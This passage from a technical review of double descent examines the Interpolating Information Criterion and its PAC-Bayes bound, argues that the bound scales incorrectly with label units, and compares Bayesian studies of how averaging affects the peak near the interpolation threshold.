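where a lower value is better. For neural networks, the matrix XXᵀ becomes one that measures how sensitive the predictions are to the weights, and there is another term for the curvature of the set of interpolating solutions. The number of parameters has no term of its own.

In the earlier example with 100 pure-noise labels, the criterion averages 1.61 at 110 features, 0.37 at 200 and 0.04 at 1,000. Like the squared norm of the weights, it falls through the second descent. Hodgkinson and colleagues tested the criterion on random Fourier features with samples of 1,000 MNIST digits. They used BIC for small models and IIC for large ones, and the combined curve showed double descent once they left out the region around the threshold. Part of that shape comes from switching formulas, since BIC penalises the number of parameters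 and IIC mainly penalises the norm.

Hodgkinson, Salomone and colleagues (2023), in *A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion*, use the same approach to derive a PAC-Bayes bound. For squared error with one output per example and a large training set, the average test error of posterior draws is at most

½ [1 + log 2π + IIC + dispersion + (2/n) log(1/δ)]

plus small corrections. The dispersion term measures how widely the loss varies because of noise in the data. The bound applies to many kinds of model and regulariser, and it would seem to provide what earlier bounds lacked, a complexity term for interpolating models that can fall with size.

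But the formula cannot be a valid bound on squared error in general, because it scales incorrectly with the units of the labels. In linear regression, dividing every label by 10 divides the squared error by 100, but it lowers IIC by log 100, or 4.6, whatever the error was. In the example with 1,000 features, this puts the bound below −0.8 at 95% confidence, although squared error can't be negative. This happens because the marginal likelihood of real-valued labels is a probability density, which can exceed 1, so its negative logarithm is not a true code length. A true PAC-Bayes penalty for an exact fit to real-valued labels would be infinite, as in the earlier regression example.

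Changing the units shifts the criterion by the same amount for every model, so the criterion can still rank interpolating models. Hodgkinson and colleagues report no experiments with the bound itself.

### Whether the Bayesian results disagree

| Work | Curve | Peak near the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Izmailov | test loss and error of averaged networks | no |
| Cheng and Spiegel | test loss of averaged SGLD networks | none pronounced |
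| Hodgkinson and colleagues, Gaussian processes | average test loss of single draws at low temperature | yes, when kernel regression has one |
| Hodgkinson and colleagues, Gaussian processes | marginal likelihood with a tuned prior | no |
| Polson and Sokolov | test error of least-norm polynomials | yes |

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from what the curves measure. The studies that find no peak in test loss average predictions from many networks, and Cheng and Spiegel's networks can also leave noisy labels unfitted. The curves with a peak describe single least-norm fits, or posteriors that assume almost no noise and so have to fit nearly every label.

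Findings differ on whether averaging alone can remove the double descent peak. Wilson and Izmailov expect performance to improve steadily with model size when averaging is thorough and the prior is reasonable, and their networks behaved that way. In linear regression, however, averaging over interpolating models leaves the whole peak in place. To test how far image networks differ from linear regression, one could average many networks that all fit the same noisy labels, then repeat this with newly drawn label noise. Any error that remained in each average but changed with the noise would come from fitting the labels, and averaging more networks trained on those labels would not remove it.
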